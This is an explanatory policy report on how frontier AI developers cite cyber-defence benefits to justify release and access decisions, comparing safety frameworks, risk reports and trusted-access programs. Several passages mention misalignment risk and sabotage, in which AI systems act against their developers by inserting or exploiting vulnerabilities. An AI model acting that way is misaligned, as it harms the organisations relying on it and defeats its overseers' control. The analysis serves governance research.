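# How frontier AI developers use defensive benefits to justify release and access decisions

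## Defensive-benefit claims and the documents that carry them

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, decide who may use each model and under what restrictions. The decision is hard when a model has dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or designing viruses. Developers who let people use such a model often defend the choice by pointing to its benefits to people who protect others, such as security teams, maintainers of widely used software, and scientists who prepare for pandemics.

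Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, cited defensive benefits when it limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026. It said the model could beat all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the post that introduced the program, Anthropic explained that it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to use them first.

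### The parts of a claim

A defensive-benefit claim is a developer's statement that a model or program helps people protect against harm, made to justify a release or access decision. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know who gets the help, what harm it protects against, what it is being compared with, and which decision it is meant to justify.

Mythos Preview helped the organizations with access and, through them, everyone who runs their software. The harm at issue was cyberattacks on that software. Anthropic implicitly compared this with a world in which attackers get the same ability while the old flaws are still open. It also gave some evidence about existing tools. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The example doesn't show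 what a good security team could have found with the best public model of April 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, gives different reasons for two decisions. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it could be misused, but allowed some access outside the company so that defenders could benefit.

The same defensive benefit can support quite different decisions, so someone can agree that a model helps defenders and still disagree with the developer's decision about release or access. In June 2026 Anthropic again pointed to the help Glasswing had given defenders in its launch post for Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it released for general use with added safeguards. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had argued for wide access. It objected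 to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and proposed to let in as many defenders as OpenAI could verify.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both attackers and defenders, who begin with the same search. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and an exploit is the code or method that does so. Writing exploits is also partly defensive work, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender, Google's AI agent for repairing code, builds and runs exploits in an isolated environment for this purpose. A developer that blocks all exploit writing therefore also blocks some defenders.

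Biology has the same problem. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of research abilities that speed up drug discovery but could also make biological weapons easier to develop. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

In software, a defender's discovery protects people only at the end of a chain of steps:

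1. Someone finds a suspected vulnerability and confirms that it is real.
2. The finder reports it privately to those who maintain the software and waits an agreed time before publishing it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.
3. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.
4. Users install the patch.

Anthropic followed this order with the flaws it described in April. It published details of some that maintainers had already patched. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details, which lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw.

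The wait between the last two steps is dangerous because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). AI can also help with patches, but people still have to review and install them, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, three security organizations, warned in a joint report that in the near term attackers with AI would probably overwhelm organizations by finding and exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them, CyberScoop reported. It therefore matters which step a developer's number refers to, because very few machines may be protected even after a developer has found a thousand flaws.

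### Ways of releasing a model

Developers have four main options, from the narrowest to the widest:

- Internal use. Only the developer's own staff run the model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement.
- Trusted access. Vetted users get a more capable or less restricted model than the public does.
- General release. Any customer can use the model, usually with safeguards such as classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.
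- Open weights. The developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

Trusted access and general release are usually closed deployments, in which the model stays on the developer's or a partner's servers and the company can monitor how people use it and cut them off. According to the release history on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company had to cut off all Mythos 5 users for a while in 2026 because of US export controls, which it could not have done with open weights.

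Anthropic explained in a shared system card that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5 with the relevant safeguards lifted. In August 2026, Anthropic added a narrower kind of access, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of its code scanner receive a list of flaws and suggested patches that Mythos 5 produced, but cannot give the model instructions of their own. This gets defensive results to more people while making it much harder for any of them to ask the model for an attack.

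Trusted access also gives developers a new kind of power because they choose which defenders get the strongest tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

### What each kind of document is for

Defensive-benefit claims turn up in several kinds of document, and the same sentence commits a developer to more in one kind than in another.

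A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that helped start the practice. Wording matters most in these documents because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

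But companies can rewrite their frameworks. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them from 2026, so a reader has to look up which one was in force on the day of a decision. The policy also does not determine every decision. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic stated that the policy was not the reason for withholding the model.

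A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the risks of all its models, and it includes a judgment on whether benefits justify those risks, so it is the natural place to look for a defensive benefit weighed against a risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but largely reliant on self-reporting. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, has been able to ask for outside review of a Risk Report.

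A system card covers one model and mostly describes what the developer did and measured. The card for Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages of tests. It also updates the Risk Report, as Anthropic's policy requires whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. Statements in a system card are specific enough for others to catch mistakes. Anthropic corrected several in the Mythos Preview card the day after publication, including a quotation from an older model that it had attributed to Mythos Preview.

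Most readers will meet a defensive-benefit claim in a launch post, which is partly advertising. In the Fable 5 post, the sentence about Glasswing's help for defenders includes no figure, and prices and customer feedback appear further down. Statements about the future in such posts need to be read literally. Anthropic wrote in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to have models of that class at scale. CyberScoop later summarized the company's position as a refusal to release Mythos-class models to the public because they lacked sufficient safeguards. When Fable 5 came out in June, anyone who had taken the April statement as a promise about the whole class would have felt misled, though Anthropic had made no such promise. Commitments with dates are more useful because readers can check whether they were met. In the Glasswing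 post, for example, Anthropic committed to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Program pages set out who can get access and on what terms, so they are good evidence of the rules but hardly any evidence of benefit. The page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, lists three levels of access, the proof of identity and security work that applicants must supply, and uses that remain prohibited for everyone, such as extortion and election interference. Developers also revise these pages. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three in October 2026 and announced stricter login rules for mid-December.

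Finally, developers publish threat-intelligence reports that describe misuse they found on their own services and what they did to stop it. These reports can support the case for closed deployment, because a developer can only catch misuse it can see. But closed deployment also leaves the records with the developer, so outsiders can rarely check the details.

### From grants to restricted models, 2023 to 2026

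AI developers were claiming defensive benefits before they made the release and access decisions that those claims now support. In 2023 OpenAI launched a $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program so that AI would "benefit defenders first and most". The program offered grants in increments of $10,000, rejected offensive projects, and aimed to develop ways of measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. No release depended on it. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) still presented the program as support for research.

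The models changed, and OpenAI says it began adding safeguards specific to cybersecurity in 2025. Such safeguards also hinder legitimate security work, and in February 2026 the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes them for people who verify their identity. Glasswing followed on April 7. On April 14, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions on security work. On May 7, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next version.

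Google took the same approach that summer. In July it introduced a model for finding and patching flaws (Popa and Flynn, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*). In September it opened the Fairwind Program, which offers its cyber defense tools to governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google's next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, went first to trusted defenders, without cyber guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later.

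By autumn, all three companies were giving vetted defenders earlier access or better terms than everyone else. The public's wait could be short. Nine weeks separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5. Google limited Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders on October 29 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*) and had opened it to paying developers and businesses by November 10 (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). That left only twelve days at most for maintainers to write patches and users to install them.

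OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first to a small number of approved customers because of the risk of misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). GPT-6.2 Cyber followed less than a month later, on December 2, with up to $25 million in Amazon cloud credits for cybersecurity in critical services. OpenAI called the model's abilities unprecedented but gave no test results in the announcement, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场*).

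### Questions for judging a claim

Someone who wants to judge a defensive-benefit claim can take these questions in order:

1. Where did the benefit enter the decision? The developer may have weighed it under its safety framework, or mentioned it only in a launch post.
2. Does the benefit lower the risk, or does it only count against it? Fixing flaws before attackers find them lowers the very risk the model raises, which is the hardening argument. A new medicine leaves the risk of cyberattacks where it was and can at most outweigh it, which is the offset argument.
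3. How much of the evidence can an outsider check?
4. Did defenders get a head start, meaning time with the capability before attackers could use a similar one, and did they use it to get patches installed?
5. Does the evidence suit the kind of help on offer? Repairing code, vetting users, banning malicious accounts and preparing for pandemics protect people in different ways.
6. What did outside reviewers find, especially about the counterfactual, meaning what defenders would have managed without the model?
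7. Did the developer deliver the program it promised?

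## Finding where benefits count in a safety framework

Most safety frameworks describe the benefits of AI in their opening pages, but a benefit can affect a decision only if it is part of the test the company applies. The quickest way to find that test is to search the document for words such as "benefit", "justified", "marginal" and "residual", then read the whole clause to see what triggers it, what the company has to show and who approves the result.

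The introduction to version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as part of how the company aims to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is a statement of purpose, and the corresponding requirement is in section 3.3, which sets out what a Risk Report must contain.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Section 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) requires each Risk Report to include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether, and if so why, it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". Version 3.1, which was in force when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, has the same wording.

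The clause requires little more than an explanation. It does not define a benefit, so both repaired software and discounts for charities can count. Anthropic does not have to measure the benefit or estimate what would have happened without its models. The same section is much more specific about risk. It requires Anthropic to report test results and safeguards for each model the report covers, and to assess the remaining risk.

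Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. For a significantly more capable model between reports, Anthropic must provide an update covering that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new risk-benefit determination at that point. A model can therefore reach customers months before Anthropic explains in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks. The policy does require an assessment of each covered model, though Anthropic may treat similar models as a group.

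Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect feedback from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used a different test. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the original 2023 policy, as GovAI recounts, Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Large benefits did not exempt Anthropic from that commitment.

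Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that the overall risk depends on many developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic no longer judges its releases by the promise it made in 2025.

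### When the argument rests on marginal risk

A developer can also defend a model by arguing that it adds little danger because similar models already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. A model can have low marginal risk because competing models are just as dangerous.

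The policy has a special procedure for such arguments. It applies if Anthropic determines that the absolute risk across the industry is high and if it justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds. The Risk Report must then also cover:

- how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment
- the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
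- what Anthropic did to warn the public and to encourage regulation

The benefits in this list include Anthropic's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. So the company can count the value of being a frontier developer, as well as any help its models give defenders.

If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. If it plays a smaller role, the policy still requires the extra analysis, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report themselves. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major.

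This matters for cyber defense because Anthropic partly justified Glasswing by predicting that similar abilities would soon spread. The same prediction can support a marginal-risk argument that releasing this model adds less danger if attackers will have one like it anyway. A reader who finds the prediction in a Risk Report should check whether Anthropic used it to justify going ahead, and whether the board and the Trust signed.

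In one situation, benefits are not part of the test. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it commits to requiring a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delaying development and deployment as needed. A model is "highly capable" if it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

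### What the February Risk Report counted

The February report was the first under the new policy, and Claude Opus 4.6 was then Anthropic's most capable model. The benefits chapter starts by saying that Anthropic wanted to count only its own impact beyond that of the industry as a whole. This is a demanding counterfactual test, since other companies would offer capable models even without Anthropic.

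Anthropic then said that staying at the frontier lets it put extra effort into especially useful applications, work out safety practices that competitors might copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofits, software connectors that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, published methods for training and testing models, and support for California's Senate Bill 53.

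None of them is a cyber-defense result. Glasswing did not exist yet, but Anthropic was already studying how people use AI models in cyberattacks so that it could develop defenses. It mentioned this work in an appendix, as research on risks outside the report's priorities.

The examples also fall short of the chapter's own standard. The number of scientists who used a connector shows that people wanted it, but Anthropic did not estimate what they would have achieved with another company's model. The missing estimate made little difference in February, because even a modest benefit can outweigh a low risk, and Anthropic rated the risk from each of its priority threats as low or very low, though with substantial uncertainty about novel chemical and biological weapons.

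Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because it left the company well placed to do useful things as a frontier company. That position is hardly evidence that any particular model has helped defenders, and the same argument would support almost any release that kept the company competitive.

Anthropic cautioned that by building powerful models, it may speed up other developers who have weaker safeguards, and said it could not tell whether this is good or bad overall. It also wrote that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose.

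### What changed in August

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under the reasoning the company gave in February, its argument should by then have relied more on the benefits.

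The benefits chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August does include a cyber-defense program. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarizes its list, which begins with Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and an extended delay. The other items include:

- limits on the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons
- support for state safety laws and opposition to federal rules that would override them
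- safeguards and research on alignment
- publication of information about models and risks
- work on disruption in the labor market

The first item combines a benefit of the model with a safeguard. The benefit is that defenders with a strong model may get flaws fixed. The safeguard is delaying everyone else's access, which avoids a danger that Anthropic itself would have created and belongs with the other measures that reduce risk.

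Anthropic again concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a news item on Webull. As in February, the conclusion covers the company's activities as a whole, so readers still have to assess separately whether Glasswing justified a particular release.

In the foreword to its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that cyber defenders had directed Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. This is the number of flaws found, not patches installed. The report is meant to show Anthropic's progress toward its charter, so including the figure there doesn't show that Anthropic weighed it against the risk of releasing a model.

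### Cyberattack is missing from the priority threats

Weighing a benefit against a risk works only if both are on the scale. Version 3.1 of the policy sets thresholds for four threats:

- help with known types of chemical and biological weapons
- help with novel weapons of that kind
- sabotage by AI systems
- automated research and development

The August report has three threat models, according to the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The February Risk Report has a chapter on each. Human attackers' use of Claude to break into computer systems is not a priority threat in either report.

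Some cyber risk is covered under sabotage and misalignment. In the February report, sabotage includes an AI system inserting or exploiting vulnerabilities inside an organization that relies on it, and the incidents that Anthropic cited in August affected its misalignment rating. But these cases involve a model acting against its developer's wishes, which is a different problem from a criminal asking a model for an exploit and getting one.

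Anthropic explained its selection of threats in February. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and it thought focusing on a few threats would produce better safeguards than spreading its effort across many. It prefers threats that combine high damage with high likelihood, in which AI plays a clear part, and that look plausible given history. Anthropic doesn't apply these criteria to cyberattack in the appendix that lists them, so readers can't see why it left cyberattack out.

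The lack of a risk chapter on cyber misuse was less of a problem when the benefits chapter had no cyber-defense result either. Since August, Glasswing has counted as a benefit, which tilts the comparison in favor of release. To correct for this, a reader has to weigh the defensive benefit against the cyber test results and safeguards in the system cards.

Anthropic could fix this without rewriting its policy, because the listed threats are only the minimum that a Risk Report must cover.

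### The decision on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cyber abilities, which were the source of the danger from Mythos Preview. This gap helps to explain why, according to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic did not base its decision to withhold the model on the policy.

Anthropic made the decision at its own discretion, though outside accounts can make it look like the result of a formal risk process. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a publication on the governance of AI adoption, accurately reports that Anthropic "concluded broad release was not responsible". In Version 3.1 of its policy, which had taken effect five days before the announcement, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development or deployment even where the policy did not require it.

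The defensive benefit entered the decision in the same informal way, through the system card and the Glasswing post rather than a risk-benefit determination. The August Risk Report credited the program four months later.

Discretion let Anthropic be more cautious than its rules required. But it also means that no cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy determines when such a model can be released to the public, or how much benefit to defenders would be enough. So for Fable 5 in June, the relevant evidence was the strength of the new safeguards and the state of the patches, and readers have to look outside the policy for both.

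### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers give benefits a smaller formal role. The dates below show which version of each framework a clause comes from.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a tracked category. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cybersecurity is a tracked category, whereas Anthropic's priority threats leave it out. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or an appointee decides, and a board committee can review the decision.

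The framework treats restricted access as a possible safeguard, on the grounds that trusted users are unlikely to cause severe harm. Trusted Access for Cyber fits this clause well, but the clause concerns who is excluded from access and does not count the benefits of vetted defenders using the model.

OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause. If another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because they limit how far the safeguards can fall, whereas Anthropic's procedure mainly governs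 what the company must explain and who must approve it.

Google DeepMind spoke of weighing overall benefits against risks when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The September 2025 version applies a narrower test once a model reaches a critical capability level, a threshold at which it could pose severe risks, including cyberattack, without safeguards. The company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before external deployment. Google DeepMind also notes that some safeguards are worth much less to society if other developers don't adopt them, which leaves room for arguments about marginal risk.

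Under version 2 of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, staff list a model's anticipated benefits at the planning stage, but approval depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, presented benefits as the reason to build advanced AI and tied release to risk thresholds. In both versions, a large expected benefit can be a reason to start a project but does not make up for a model's failure on risk.

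A cyber-defense claim in a launch post from OpenAI, Google or Meta is therefore usually an additional public argument. Under the clauses described here, the claim is not needed to release a model with adequate safeguards and cannot make up for inadequate ones.

### Who checks the judgment

Anthropic's policy is the only one of these that calls for an explicit judgment on benefits, so it matters whether outsiders review that judgment. The policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits so much that readers can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. When the Trust asks for a review, it can choose a whole report or individual sections, and it approves the reviewers.

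The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They judge whether the report has enough information to assess the risks and how strong its reasoning is, and they identify where they disagree with its key claims. Their task under the policy doesn't specifically include checking evidence of benefits, although they could object to the risk-benefit determination as a key claim.

Review has so far been more limited in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers one part of the August report, which does not include the benefits chapter. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions, whereas the policy's full review procedure lets reviewers publish anything except confidential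 information.

Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year. The check covers only procedure, so it could establish that a Risk Report includes a risk-benefit determination, but not whether that determination is right.

The table compares the main clauses at the three developers whose cyber programs feature most in this debate.

| Clause | Who decides | Evidence of benefit | Outside review |
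|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4: risk-benefit determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An explanation, with no set standard of evidence | If the Trust requests it, or if a heavily redacted report covers "highly capable" models |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: marginal risk | The same two, plus the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role | A discussion of benefits, "if any" | Same as above |
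| OpenAI, April 2025: sufficient safeguards | Chief executive or an appointee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None required | Optional |
| OpenAI, April 2025: marginal risk | Same as above | None required | Optional, but OpenAI must announce the change |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: safety case | Internal governance body | None required | Not required for approval |

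## Telling risk reduction apart from benefits that offset risk

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed Project Glasswing among the benefits that justify the company's risks. But if Glasswing partners fixed flaws before attackers found them, they also lowered the risk. A developer can therefore cite the same program to argue that the benefits offset the risk and that the risk is smaller, but the two arguments need different evidence.

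In the hardening argument, defensive use is part of the risk estimate:

> harm after release = baseline harm × change in attackers' success × share of harm left after defenders act

Harm after release is the product of three factors. The first is baseline harm, which is the harm attackers would cause if the developer withheld the model. The second is above 1 if the model helps attackers, and the third is below 1 if defenders use it to prevent harm. Release lowers the risk only if the second and third factors multiply to less than 1.

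In the offset argument, the developer leaves the risk unchanged and weighs other benefits against it, such as new medicines or cheaper software. These benefits are often measured in different units from the harm and go to different people. For example, faster coding at a software company does not compensate a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates risk reduction from offsetting benefits in a mathematical model of whether to publish an AI model's weights. It defines welfare as the benefits over time, minus the harm over time, minus a one-time loss for anything irreversible, such as copies of the weights in circulation. Defenders' work changes the harm, while privacy, competition and local control count as benefits.

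### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose cyberattacks do 100 units of harm a year, and a developer has a model that could help both attackers and defenders. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Change in attackers' success | Share of harm left | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| General release | 1.30 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Restricted access | 1.03 | 0.88 | about 91 |
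| No release, but a rival's model is out | 1.30 | 0.90 | 117 |
| General release after the rival's | 1.30 | 0.80 | 104 |

If harm starts at 100 units and general release makes attackers 30% more successful, harm rises to 130 units. Defenders who remove 20% of that prevent 26 units, but the remaining 104 are still slightly more than before the release. They would have to remove about 23% to bring harm back to 100 units.

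With restricted access, fewer defenders have the model and they remove only 12% of the harm. But attackers gain just 3%, through leaks and misuse by vetted users, so harm falls to about 91.

Now suppose that a rival has already released a similar model. Attackers are 30% more successful, defenders who use the rival's model remove 10% of the harm, and total harm is 117. If the developer's own model gives attackers no further help and lets defenders remove 20% instead of 10%, general release lowers the total to 104. That is still more than the 100 expected if no such model existed, so whether the release reduces risk depends on which situation it is compared with. It also depends on how the developer releases the model.

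A small percentage change can matter a great deal when the underlying harm is large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic put the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, and 4% of that would be $20 billion.

A total can also hide who bears the harm. Suppose half of the 100 units falls on large companies, which use the model to remove 38% of the harm they face, and half falls on clinics and schools, which remove only 2%. Total harm after general release is still 104, but harm to the companies falls from 50 to about 40, while harm to the clinics and schools rises from 50 to about 64.

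### What a developer has to show for hardening

The case for hardening is most convincing when attackers will get the capability anyway. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) that attackers can use open models just behind the frontier, steal advanced ones or build their own. If defenders don't have the capability in the meantime, organizations become steadily more exposed.

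Commey's model makes this argument precise. A group's gain by a given date from the release of an AI model equals the AI model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute without the release. If skilled attackers need six months on average to get a substitute and defenders need two years, the chance of still lacking one after a year is about 14% for the attackers and 61% for the defenders. If the AI model is equally useful to both, release mainly helps defenders.

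The same model also yields two replies. First, if the capability is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, attackers gain slightly more (0.68 against 0.61), even though they could have found a substitute sooner. Second, opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and would hardly ever get a substitute on their own, gain almost the full usefulness of the capability from a public release.

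A developer who makes the hardening argument therefore has to estimate both factors for the same period and the same kind of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) models the attackers' side by comparing a baseline in which AI plays no significant part with a situation in which every attacker in a scenario makes full use of it. The scenarios include email scams, data theft with purchased passwords, floods of traffic that knock services offline, and ransomware that gets in through a flaw in a public-facing application. Patches directly block only the last of these, so even excellent patching would leave much of the harm from AI-assisted attacks untouched.

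The developer also has to show that defenders needed this model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Its examples include training staff to recognize phishing, building spare capacity into critical infrastructure and planning rapid repairs. Society can do much of this without wider access to a new model, so a developer can't credit a release with all the protection that follows it. In the invented example, if defenders would have removed 8% of the harm anyway with older tools, the result of 91 under restricted access should be compared with 92, which makes it hardly an improvement.

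Most weak hardening arguments leave out one of the factors. Some developers count the flaws that defenders found without estimating what attackers gained. Others count patches that haven't been installed, which leave the third factor close to 1.

### Choosing who gets the model first

Restricted access does best in the invented example because it affects the two sides so differently. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls this differential access, which it defines as "strategically shaping access" to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders have the advantage. It proposes three levels that get stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

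- Promote Access: the developer makes the capability widely available and actively encourages defenders to use it. Attackers can use it too.
- Manage Access: the developer checks who users are and controls which capabilities they get. This takes more administration and may slow adoption.
- Deny by Default: only a few carefully vetted defenders get access, so many organizations go without direct help.

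The institute recommends choosing defenders by how securely they can use the capability and how much others depend on them. A supplier that fixes widely used software protects customers who never use the model. The institute also proposes that a tightly controlled team run simulated attacks for organizations that could not safely use the model themselves.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, fix it and get the patch installed, while the attacker only needs a working exploit, which it can build by reverse-engineering the patch. When both sides always had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly changed. Faster tools helped the defender, but they also helped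 the attacker build an exploit sooner, and users didn't install patches any faster.

When only the defender had Mythos Preview for 24 weeks and the attacker had only Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency of attacks was 0.27 and the defender lost about a quarter less than under public release. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues based the two sides' abilities on estimates from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, and chose the developer's cost of delay themselves. They also assumed that no attacker gets the model early.

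Early access is useful only if defenders turn it into protection in time. In one of Commey's examples, defenders have a year of exclusive access but need two years on average to deploy protection, while attackers need three months on average to find a substitute. The chance that the defenders finish first is 11%. Even unlimited exclusive access would raise it only to 11.1%, because the attackers would usually find a substitute before the defenders finished.

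This is also the main criticism of the existing programs. The team that coined "differential access" argued in Lawfare in 2026 that neither Anthropic's small program nor OpenAI's wider one includes a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity where organizations need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call both programs important but limited in scope, and want the US government to expand such efforts.

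### When a similar model is already available

The rows with a rival model in the example are a marginal-risk argument, since they count only what the new model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for making such an argument properly. An analyst has to:

1. identify the threat and the attackers
2. describe the risk that exists without the model
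3. describe the existing defenses
4. show what the model adds to the risk
5. consider how easily new defenses could counter the addition
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

The fifth step covers much of the hardening argument. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so a developer can't reuse that judgment without rechecking both the risk and the assumption.

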